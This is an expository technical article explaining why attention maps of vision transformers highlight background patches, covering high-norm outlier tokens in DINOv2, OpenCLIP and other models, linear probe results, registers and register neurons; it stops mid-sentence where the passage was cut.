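# Why attention maps of vision transformers light up the background instead of the object

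## What an attention map of a vision transformer shows

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. It passes information between them through attention: for each patch, the network computes a set of weights over all the patches and takes a weighted average. An attention map displays one such set of weights as a heat map on the patch grid. People commonly use these maps to find out which part of a picture a model relied on. In many widely used models, the map for a photograph of a dog shows a few intense dots on the sky, the wall or the grass, and the dog is barely visible, although people expect the map to highlight the dog's shape.

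The meaning of the dots depends on what the weights do inside the network, which is easiest to see by following one image through it.

### From patches to a summary of the image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length $D$, which happens to be 768 as well in the model size called ViT-Base. This vector is the *patch token*, and it keeps that name through all the layers, although its contents change at each one.

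Before the first layer, the network adds a *position embedding* to each patch token, a learned vector specific to the patch's place in the grid. Without it, the later layers would have no information about where each patch was. The network also puts an extra token, the *CLS token* (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence, which makes the sequence 197 tokens long. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image. Its state after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image and is the only input to the classifier.

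Each layer updates all 197 tokens in two steps. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the steps are

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, the operation that produces the weights. LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. As a result, a token with a very long vector does not enter the next operation at its full length. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. The terms added at the end of each line are the *residual connections*, through which a layer adds to a token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. Attention is the only one of these operations that moves information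 between tokens.

In self-attention every token produces three shorter vectors through learned linear maps: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

The output for token $i$ is then the average of all the value vectors under those weights:

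$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-Base, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing with that length. The exponential divided by the sum beneath it is the *softmax* function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights that one token gives out sum to one. A patch can therefore dim merely because another became brighter, and a token cannot reduce the total weight it gives out. The exponential also magnifies differences. If the scaled dot product of one patch exceeds that of another by 3.9, the first patch receives about fifty times the weight.

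Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own maps for queries, keys and values. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and passes the result through another learned matrix. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one image produces 144 tables of weights, each with 197 rows and 197 columns.

### Drawing the map

An attention map uses very few of these numbers. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, try to clear up the field's loose vocabulary, and their definition is the usual one: take the final layer, take the weights that go with the query of the CLS token, and average them over the heads. For patch $j$ the map shows

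$$m_j = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(L,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,j}$$

where $L$ is the last layer and $H$ the number of heads. In ViT-Base that means 12 rows of weights out of 28,368. The 196 averages go back to their places on the 14 by 14 grid, and a colour scale does the rest.

The picture depends on the script that draws it. Facebook's *visualize attention*, the drawing script for the DINO model of 2021, takes the same layer and the same query but saves one picture per head instead of averaging the heads. It discards the weight that the CLS token gives to itself and draws each remaining value as a flat square the size of its patch. The script sets no colour limits, so the plotting library scales the colours to the smallest and largest values of each map, and equal brightness in two maps does not mean equal weight. The script can also turn a map into a mask by keeping the largest weights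 until they add up to a chosen share of the total and blanking out the rest.

The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) defines the map differently again, as the dot products between the CLS query and the patch keys, averaged over heads, with no softmax. Contrasts in this map are generally weaker because the dot products are not exponentiated.

Some models have no CLS token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a classifier using the average of the patch tokens did about as well as one using the CLS token, once they had adjusted the learning rate. For Swin and PVT, two model families without a CLS token, Baxevanakis and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads and queries, so the map shows how much attention each token receives from all the others together.

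Papers often print a *norm map*, which some call a feature map, next to the attention map. It plots the length of each patch token's final vector and does not use attention weights. The two maps can look nearly identical in one model and quite different in another, so a claim about one may not hold for the other.

### Where the expectation of object shapes came from

The idea that these maps ought to outline objects goes back to DINO, a model that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Although nothing in this procedure refers to objects or their boundaries, the CLS token's last-layer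 attention maps outlined the objects in the images. Different heads highlighted different objects or parts of objects, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

The pictures were also unusually detailed. The images were enlarged to 480 pixels and cut into patches of 8 pixels, which gives a 60 by 60 grid of 3,600 patches. A 14 by 14 grid would be too coarse to show such contours.

Caron and colleagues measured the resemblance by turning each map into a mask that kept 60% of the weight and comparing it with reference outlines from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation dataset. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the area that mask and outline share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. DINO scored 45.9 out of 100 for the small model with 16-pixel patches, using the best head. The same architecture trained on class labels scored 27.3, and a random baseline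 scored 22.0. With 8-pixel patches, the three scores were 44.7, 23.7 and 21.8.

A score in the forties indicates only a rough overlap, and Caron and colleagues note that the maps are smooth and were not optimised to serve as masks. The supervised model, with the same architecture and the same way of drawing the map, beat the baseline by less than two points at the finer patch size. The outlines therefore depend on the training, not only on the architecture.

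*Teaching Matters* (2022) extended the measurement to every layer and to more training methods, again using the best head and the 60% threshold. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which also train without labels, could all reach overlaps comparable with DINO's. Models trained on class labels or, like CLIP, on image captions had much lower overlap in their later layers, although their early and middle layers came closer. Averaging attention over the patch queries instead of using the CLS query gave comparable results overall, but it greatly increased CLIP's overlap in the final layer. A poor last-layer CLS map is therefore weak evidence that the network has no information about where the object is, because that information may appear in other layers or in the attention from patch queries.

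*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) credits DINO with making the map from CLS token to patches popular, but shows that DINO's maps were unrepresentative. It compares them with those of three other models: DeiT-III, which learns from class labels; OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with texts; and DINOv2, DINO's successor. All three had isolated, very bright spots away from the object, usually called *artefacts*, while DINO had none. The spots were surprising in DINOv2 because it descends directly from DINO and does well on tasks that need local detail. The paper linked DINOv2's spots to a small number of patch tokens with abnormally long vectors.

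### What three bright patches do to the picture

Part of the problem is how the map is scaled for display. Suppose the CLS token spreads its weight over 196 patches (this example uses invented numbers and leaves out the token's weight on itself). Three background patches get 0.20 each, the 43 patches covering the object get 0.004 each, and the other 150 get 0.00152 each, for a total of 0.6 + 0.172 + 0.228 = 1. The last two columns give brightness as a percentage of the largest value displayed.

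| Patches | Number | Weight each | Share of all weight | Brightness with the spots | Brightness without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright background spots | 3 | 0.20 | 60% | 100% | – |
| Object | 43 | 0.004 | 17.2% | 2% | 100% |
| Other background | 150 | 0.00152 | 22.8% | 0.8% | 38% |

An object patch has 2.6 times the weight of an ordinary background patch in both pictures. In the first, the object is at 2% of full brightness and the background at 0.8%, so a viewer sees only three dots on black. In the second, the object is at full brightness and stands out against a background at 38%. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe the same effect in real maps, where the artefacts leave the other patches with values too low to see clearly.

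The colour scale also matters. If the plotting library stretches the colours from the smallest value to the largest, as it does with the DINO script, ordinary background drops to 0% in both pictures. The object then appears at 1.2% with the spots and at 100% without them, so the second picture looks like a near-perfect outline even though its weights haven't changed.

The three spots distort masks even more. If a mask keeps 60% of the attention weight, as Caron and colleagues' masks did, it contains only the three spots, and its Jaccard similarity with the object is zero. If those three of the 196 values are dropped first and the mask keeps 60% of the remaining weight, it contains all 43 object patches and 45 background patches. Its similarity is then 43/88, or about 0.49, which is comparable to DINO's.

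Clipping the bright spots changes the map but not the model's computation. In the example, three background patches still received 60% of the attention weight, but the clipped map doesn't show this.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Discussions of attention maps often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. *Plausibility* is how well it matches what a person expects to see, such as the outline of the object. Overlap with a reference outline measures plausibility. It would measure faithfulness only if the model were known to base its output on the object, which is usually what the viewer is trying to find out.

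An attention map can meet one standard, faithfulness or plausibility, and fail the other. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and look wrong. A map that highlighted the boat would look right but mislead anyone trying to decide whether the classifier could recognise a boat on a trailer. Bright dots on an empty sky are implausible, but they may still be faithful, and finding out requires checking what information the network uses from those patches.

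Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied versions of DINOv2 with *registers*, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to hold global information. The attention maps of these models have no bright spots, but Lappe and Giese conclude that in the large models the maps still do not reflect how the model forms its summary of the image.

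### Four premises behind reading the map as an explanation

A viewer needs four premises to conclude from a bright patch that the model relied on that part of the image, whether the map is tidy or spotted.

The first premise is that each patch token still describes its own patch when it reaches the last layer. The map places a token's weight at the token's original position, regardless of what the token now contains. Residual connections support the premise because they carry earlier contents forward, but attention in all the preceding layers mixes in information from other patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads already attend across most of the image in the lowest layers, and that most heads reach widely in the second half of the network. After eleven layers of this mixing, the token from the upper left corner may contain a good deal of information from elsewhere in the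 image. And when the training objective depends only on the CLS output, it doesn't require patch tokens to keep their local content.

Reading the map this way also assumes that a patch's weight measures its contribution. Patch $j$ adds $a_j v_j$ to the output of a head, and the size of that product depends on the length of the value vector $v_j$ as much as on the weight $a_j$. A patch with weight 0.20 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.02, as does a patch with weight 0.004 and a value vector of length 5, but the map draws the first fifty times brighter. Contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel, which a map of positive weights cannot show. Averaging over heads also assumes that all heads count equally, although the matrix that joins their outputs can amplify one head and mute another.

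A third premise is that the patches supply the output. Lappe and Giese call this the *patch integration assumption*, under which the summary of the image is an average of patch features weighted by attention. This is only approximately true, even in the simplest vision transformer. The CLS token is one of the 197 tokens it attends to, so its own value vector enters the average. The residual connection then adds everything the CLS token held before the last layer, and the MLP transforms the sum. In a model with registers, their value vectors enter the average as well. The usual attention map shows none of this. If the CLS token gave 0.7 of its weight to itself and to registers, the map would show only how the remaining 0.3 divides among the patches, at full brightness, and a viewer couldn't tell that most of the weight was missing. The map could be correct about the patches even though they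 contributed only a small part of the output.

Finally, the last layer has to be enough. The CLS token gathers information from the first layer onwards, but the map shows only the last layer's attention. If the network had already recognised the dog by layer eight, say, the final layer might collect something else, or very little, and the softmax would still produce weights that add up to one for the map to display. This premise depends on the previous one, because whatever the CLS token gathered earlier reaches the output through the residual connection. For their own illustrations in 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies the weight tables of successive layers together, instead of relying on the last layer.

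## High-norm tokens in background patches

Researchers can test directly whether a patch token still describes its own patch at the last layer. Darcet and colleagues did this for the bright spots in DINOv2 after LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, worked well with DINO's features but poorly with DINOv2's. They mostly analyzed DINOv2-giant, the largest version of the model, which has 40 layers and cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

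### Finding the long vectors

The *norm* of a token is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Darcet and colleagues plotted the distribution of norms for the patch tokens at the model's output, using a small set of images. The distribution for DINOv2-giant had two peaks. Most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a small group, at the patches with artefacts, had much higher norms. They set a cutoff at 150 by hand and found 2.37% of tokens above it, which would be about six on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. They call these tokens outliers or high-norm tokens. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) later measured average norms of 434.0 for DINOv2's outliers and 57.6 for its other patch tokens, over 500 ImageNet photographs.

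The cutoff of 150 has no theoretical basis. It works for DINOv2-giant because the two peaks in its distribution of token norms are well separated, so a somewhat different cutoff would select nearly the same tokens. Other models need different cutoffs, and a model whose norms form a single peak has no natural cutoff.

Darcet and colleagues also found that the outliers' norms separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, which leaves about 25 layers in which other tokens can attend to them. During training, the outliers appear only after the first third. Of six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) have them.

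Outliers are also more common near the border of the picture than in the centre, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens are outliers. Part of this pattern was an artefact of DINOv2's training code, which shrank the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without the smoothing that normally accompanies such a reduction. This left vertical stripes in the map of outlier positions. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared, but outliers were still more common near the border. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to the habit of putting the subject of a photograph in the middle.

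Darcet and colleagues drew the last-layer attention maps of a Large DINOv2 model one head at a time and found the spots in every head, although some heads gave them more weight than others. Averaging over heads therefore does not produce the spots.

### Which models have them

Model size alone does not explain which models have outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at both the Base and Large sizes, but not in DINOv2-Base. They conclude that the training method matters as well as model size and training length, but say they could not determine which aspects of training are responsible.

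DINO's attention maps are clean, but it is unclear why. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares token norms in a Base-sized DINO and DINOv2-giant, which differ in size as well as training. DINOv2-Base has no high-norm outliers either, so the comparison cannot establish that DINO's training method prevents them.

Darcet and colleagues also found no artefacts in the Large version of MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. They suggest that this is because MAE's training objective concerns individual patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because MAE is only one model and differs from the others in many respects. Training on a whole-image summary cannot be sufficient to produce artefacts, since DINO does so and has none.

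Later work found high-norm tokens in more models. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) found them in DeiT-III Small. *DINOv3* (2025) reports them in a model with 7 billion parameters, mostly in the sky and other parts of the image with little content. Baxevanakis and colleagues drew norm maps for many publicly released models and found high-norm tokens in the largest versions of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, but also in DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP-Base. OpenCLIP-Base had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge.

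Baxevanakis and colleagues present this last result as a correction to the claim that models with more than 300 million parameters develop outliers. The correction is smaller than it looks, because the original paper based its size threshold on the DINOv2 series alone and already reported outliers in two other Base-sized models.

The plots of norm distributions are more informative than a list of models with and without outliers. OpenCLIP-Base has two humps, like DINOv2-giant, and distinct bright spots in its norm map. DINOv2-Base has one narrow, symmetric hump and a clean map. DeiT-III Small falls in between. It has a single hump from about 200 to 900 with a long tail that reaches 1,400, and its map looks noisy all over instead of spotted. In a model like that, whether a token is an outlier is a matter of degree.

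### Whether the token still describes its patch

Darcet and colleagues first compared each patch's vector with those of its four neighbours, just after the network had turned the patches into vectors and before any layer had mixed them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The patches that later became outliers were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. A typical example is a square of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky.

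This test shows that the model could discard the local content of these tokens and lose little information, because neighboring tokens hold almost the same content. The test examines only the input, so it cannot by itself show what the tokens hold forty layers later.

Darcet and colleagues examined the final tokens with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property from the vectors of a frozen network. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property that a linear map can extract.

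One probe predicted each token's position in the grid, which the position embeddings had encoded at the start. It named the exact position for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers. Its average error was 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers, so when it missed a normal token, it usually chose a position close by. Another probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for outliers. The higher error for outliers is striking because they appear in uniform patches, which should be the easiest to reconstruct, since a token that kept only the patch's average colour would already do well.

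Outliers have therefore lost much, but not all, of the accessible information about their own patches. A random guess on a 16 by 16 grid would be right 0.4% of the time, far below the probe's 22.8%. Some of that accuracy may arise because outliers are unevenly distributed over the grid, so a probe can improve its score by guessing positions where they are common.

The probes may overstate how much position and colour information the outliers lose. Darcet and colleagues appear to have trained one probe per task on normal and outlier patch tokens together, and only 2.37% of the tokens were outliers. Such a probe learns how normal tokens encode position and colour. It could fail on outliers, whose vectors are several times as long, because they encode the same information differently. Training a probe only on outliers would distinguish lost information from information that is encoded differently.

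### What the token holds instead

Darcet and colleagues tested whether a single patch token could represent the whole image. For each image in 14 classification datasets, they picked one token at random, either an outlier or a normal one, and trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset to predict the image's label from that token alone. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on six of the datasets, with the CLS token for comparison.

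| Dataset | Normal patch token | Outlier token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 general classes) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft (types of aeroplane) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars (types of car) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Flowers (species of flower) | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten general classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

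Outliers scored higher than normal tokens on all 14 datasets, and slightly higher than the CLS token on Caltech-101. The clearest result is on Aircraft, where outliers identified the type of aeroplane about four times out of five. They tend to lie on patches of empty sky, which don't show the type of aeroplane, so the information must have come from other patches through attention. The random choice of token made little difference on Aircraft, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for both outlier and normal tokens.

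On ImageNet the gap is only 3.2 points, surprisingly small next to the other datasets, but this figure does not seem stable. When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the experiment on DINOv2-giant, they got 50.04% for normal tokens and 68.33% for outliers. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested the Large model and got 73.3% for the token at the centre of the image and 84.5% for an outlier. The protocols differ too much to compare the figures directly, but outliers score higher each time.

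Someone reading an attention map from DINOv2-giant therefore can't assume that an outlier token describes its patch. A bright dot on the sky marks the position of a token that holds information about the whole image, so the viewer can't infer from it that the model found something in the sky.

The premise is also doubtful for normal tokens. Given one normal token chosen at random, a classifier picked the right ImageNet class out of a thousand 65.8% of the time. It could have used local content when the token lay on the object, but many of the tokens must have lain on the background. Normal tokens evidently also contain some information from elsewhere in the image, though on Aircraft and Cars it was far less useful than the information in the outliers.

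None of this shows that the model uses the information in the outlier tokens. A probe shows what information can be extracted from a vector, and these probes were applied after the last layer, where patch tokens can no longer affect the output of a classifier that uses only the CLS token. Testing whether information from the patch tokens reached the CLS token in earlier layers requires changing the patch tokens and observing the output.

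Wang and colleagues dispute that the outliers carry information about the image. Two outliers in the same image differed in direction by 3.1 degrees on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for two patch tokens of any kind. When they averaged the outliers within each image and compared these averages between images, the typical angle was still only 5.5 degrees. Because outliers point in almost the same direction whatever the image shows, they conclude that outliers contain essentially no information about it.

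That conclusion is hard to reconcile with 79.1% on Aircraft, and it does not follow from the angles. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 42, while a normal token in the same model has length 57.6. The part of an outlier that changes from image to image is therefore small compared with the outlier itself but nearly three-quarters as long as a normal token, and a linear probe can ignore the constant part. Outliers within one image are also closer to each other than the averages for different images are, which fits the idea that outliers hold information about the whole image. Wang and colleagues are right that most of an outlier's length is the same for every image, and they offer their own explanation of why the network produces such a large constant component.

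### The 2026 reproduction, model by model

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on DINOv2-giant and five other models, using released checkpoints instead of training their own. They estimated the norm distributions from 5,000 ImageNet validation images and labelled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. In each cell below, the first number is for normal tokens and the second is for outliers.

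| Model | Exact position (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.48 / 7.60 | 337 / 926 | 50.04 / 68.33 |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.05 / 19.18 | 383 / 522 | 55.61 / 57.00 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.53 / 7.05 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.18 / 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.76 / 8.19 | 573 / 984 | 59.22 / 69.48 |
| Swin-Small | 19.44 / 13.38 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.12 / 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 / 100.00 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.29 / 63.54 |

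Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the models divide the image into different numbers of patches.

The results for DINOv2-giant confirm the original findings, and the loss of position information is even larger than in the first study. The neighbour test gave the same result, with outliers about 2.5 times as likely as normal tokens to come from areas with little information. In DeiT-III Medium and OpenCLIP-Base, the outliers also came from patches that resembled their neighbours. They were worse than normal tokens for reconstructing pixels but about ten points better for predicting the image label.

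The position results for these two smaller models are much less convincing than the accompanying text suggests. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers underperform normal tokens across the tasks, and they cite OpenCLIP-Base as support for the original position finding. Yet its outliers did better on exact position, at 8.19% against 6.76%. They did worse on average distance, missing by 6.38 patches against 3.87, but the same discussion gives accuracy priority over distance. Both results could occur if outliers recur at the same few positions, because a probe that guessed one of those would often be exactly right and otherwise far off. In DeiT-III Medium, the accuracies are nearly equal and the outliers have the smaller average distance. Only DINOv2-giant therefore provides strong evidence that outliers lose position information, whereas all three models provide evidence that they lose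 pixel information and gain information about the label.

### What a percentile cutoff selects

Labelling the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers produces a group of "outliers" even in a model that has none. This is harmless for DINOv2-giant. If 2.37% of its tokens are true outliers, the rule puts about one in six of them in the normal group, where they make up less than half a percent of the tokens. In DINOv2-Small, however, the "outliers" are just the upper end of an ordinary range, since Baxevanakis and colleagues themselves say that this model's norm map has no artefacts.

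They nevertheless count DINOv2-Small among the models whose outliers hold less local information, and elsewhere use it as the contrasting case without outliers. It is more useful as a contrast, because it shows roughly how large a difference a percentile cutoff produces when there are no outliers. In DINOv2-Small, the top 2% of tokens had position accuracy 9 points lower, pixel error 36% higher, and label accuracy 1.4 points higher. In DINOv2-giant, the differences were 38 points, 175% and 18 points, well beyond what the cutoff alone seems to produce. A nine-point drop in position accuracy would therefore be poor evidence that a model had repurposed any tokens.

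In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) studied layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. They labelled the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers, although that rate comes from DINOv2-giant. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few recognisable features, and found that the features of these tokens mostly described background and texture. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by only 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for features learned from all tokens. Varma and colleagues infer that high-norm tokens carry texture information.

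If DINOv2-Small has no real outliers in layer 8, Varma and colleagues' result describes ordinary background patches whose vectors are somewhat longer than average. That would also explain why removing the features changed so little. A plot of the norms in that layer would show whether the outliers form a separate group. Varma and colleagues limit their claims to this layer of this model, and their result shouldn't count against the classification experiments on DINOv2-giant.

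### Swin, PVT and models without attention

Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers. They start with small patches and merge them in stages, so the final grid is coarse. Swin also restricts attention to small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer. Both summarize the image by averaging their final patch tokens instead of using a CLS token.

The high-norm tokens in Swin and PVT-b2 behave differently from those in DINOv2-giant. In Swin, they cluster on meaningful regions of the image instead of appearing as isolated dots, and their patches resemble their neighbours only slightly more than other patches do. They are worse than normal tokens for predicting exact position but better for reconstructing pixels, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had lost local content. They are also two points better for predicting labels. In PVT-b2, the high-norm tokens are worse for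 both pixels and labels, and their patches resemble their neighbours about as much as other patches do.

Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT-b2's 100% accuracy on position to the model's convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches and so preserve spatial order. They also conclude that tokens with larger norms contain more information about position, since accuracy falls as they widen the group from the top 2% of tokens by norm to the top 50%.

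A simpler possible explanation for the 100% accuracy is that the longest vector nearly always occurs at the same grid position. PVT's final grid has 49 positions (7 by 7), so the top 2% amounts to about one token per image. If that token is nearly always in the same place, a probe can score 100% by detecting a long vector and outputting that position. Accuracy would then fall as the group widened to include tokens from other positions, as it did. PVT's norm maps also show large norms concentrated in particular regions. Counting how often each position held the longest vector would show whether this explanation is right. Until someone does so, the 100% is weak evidence about what these tokens contain.

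Outside transformers, too, a large norm does not always mean the same thing. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) reports a similar classification test on VMamba and MambaOut, two vision networks that do not use attention. In MambaOut, the tokens with the largest norms gave the best accuracy, and adding others lowered it. In VMamba, whose high-norm tokens lie on the background, accuracy rose as more tokens were included, so the high-norm tokens did not hold most of the class information. A viewer therefore cannot tell from a norm map alone whether its bright spots hold a summary of the image.

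### High norm and high attention

Darcet and colleagues use "artefact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" almost interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues argue that this is safe for DINOv2-giant, where the attention map and the norm map are nearly identical, but not in general. In DINOv2-Large, they found patches that dominate the attention map without standing out in the norm map. They propose calling these patches *high-attention tokens* and reserving "high-norm" for tokens whose vectors are long.

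Layer normalisation removes differences in length before a layer computes attention, so making a patch token ten times as long without changing its direction would leave its key and the attention it receives practically the same. A long token receives a large weight only if its direction, after normalisation, produces a key that matches other tokens' queries. High norm and high attention occur together in DINOv2-giant, but the definition of attention does not guarantee this.

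*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) separates "massive" tokens, which take a disproportionate share of attention in the middle and late layers, from "artifacts", meaning noise in the features. It notes that registers reduce the number of massive tokens without fully removing the noise. Other papers use these terms differently, so a claim that a method removes artifacts can mean different things in different papers.

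DINOv2-Large is a less clear example of the distinction than it first appears. Baxevanakis and colleagues report in an appendix that a very small number of high-norm outliers remain in its final norm map and spoil it, although their main text describes a much clearer map. They also say that the original analysis used only DINOv2-giant, but Darcet and colleagues printed norm maps for their own DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2-Large models and found that the artefacts matched norm outliers in all three. The two studies may disagree because they examined different versions of DINOv2-Large. Darcet and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet-22k, a public dataset of labelled photographs, while the released model was trained on a larger private collection.

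The size of the norms also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch norm across the layers of the released DINOv2-Large, which they number from 0 to 23. It jumped at layer 17, where a few neurons add very large values to certain tokens, and dropped again in the output of the final layer. They therefore looked for outliers in the output of layer 22.

The usual attention map is computed from the tokens that enter the last layer, while the norm map shows the tokens that leave it. If the last layer shortens the long vectors, a patch can have a very large norm when the network computes the attention weights and a fairly ordinary one in the norm map. On this reading, many of the high-attention tokens in DINOv2-Large had high norms that the last layer reduced before the norm map recorded them. Plotting the norms at the input to the last layer for the same images would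 show how many did. Norm and attention would still be distinct, but a convincing example of the difference would need a token that received heavy attention without having had a long vector in any earlier layer.

The spots in DINOv2-Large also hold similar information to those in the giant model. In Jiang and colleagues' probe, an outlier token scored 84.5% on ImageNet, only 1.1 points below the CLS token. So a bright patch in the attention map may not describe its own part of the image, even if the final norm map shows no spot there.

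## How a token comes to draw most of the attention

In the models where researchers have traced the bright spots layer by layer, a handful of neurons lengthen certain patch tokens, and heavy attention to those tokens follows. The neurons belong to the MLPs, which process each token separately. Each neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n$, a number that depends on the token $x$, and an output vector $w_n$, which is the same for every token and every image. The MLP adds up the products:

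$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n + b$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant. The residual connection then adds the result to the token, so a few very active neurons whose output vectors point the same way can make the token's vector several times longer in one step.

### The jump at layer 6 of OpenCLIP

Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the 12-layer OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6. The largest attention weight that the CLS token gave to any patch, measured in each layer, rose right after this jump, so heavy CLS attention can't be lengthening the patch vectors within a single pass.

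They then measured each layer 6 neuron's average activation at the patch with the longest vector and at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. Of the layer's 3,072 neurons, fewer than ten were consistently very active at the outlier. A map of where one of these neurons is active nearly matches the norm map, including the weaker outliers as well as the strongest one. The neurons are therefore not tied to a particular place in the grid.

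### Finding the neurons and moving the spots

Jiang and colleagues call these *register neurons* and find them with a simple ranking. For each image $I_i$ in a set of $M$ images, they list the outlier positions $O_i$, meaning the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold. Neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ then gets the score

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i, p)$$

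which is its average activation at outlier positions. The neurons with the highest scores are the register neurons. For OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues set the norm threshold at 75, kept the top ten neurons, and searched only up to layer 5, before the outliers appear. The neurons they edit in this model are thus upstream of the jump, and editing them changes the activations in layer 6 as well.

The score does not subtract a neuron's activation at ordinary patches, so a neuron that is highly active everywhere would also rank high. An intervention provides better evidence. Jiang and colleagues copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a randomly chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other positions. The rest of the network then ran as usual. At the last layer, only the chosen patch had the long vector and the heavy CLS attention. By choosing several patches at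 once, they could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart.

Random neurons, chosen in the same numbers from the same layers, had little effect and did not create an outlier even when Jiang and colleagues gave them the register neurons' high activations. A high activation is therefore not enough, and the direction of the neuron's output vector must matter. In layer 5, the output vectors of register neurons, unlike those of random neurons, have unusually large entries at the same few coordinates, such as 579 and 408.

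Jiang and colleagues used misleading text to test what happens to a patch when it becomes an outlier. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies a picture when someone has written the name of another object on it. On about 1,000 such pictures, the written word determined the answer 50.5% of the time. This fell to 7.5% when the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, and to 7.6% when they covered the writing with a flat colour instead. They infer that the model loses the content of an outlier patch rather than moving it to another token.

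The interventions show that register neurons cause both the long vectors and the attention those tokens draw. They do not show that length itself attracts attention, because the neurons change a token's length and direction together.

### Switching the neurons off

OpenCLIP relies on the outliers. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activations to another token, the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 22% (reported as about 20% in the paper). In zero-shot classification, the model matches images to class names without further training.

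A follow-up experiment narrows down what that is. With the neurons still off, Jiang and colleagues gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$:

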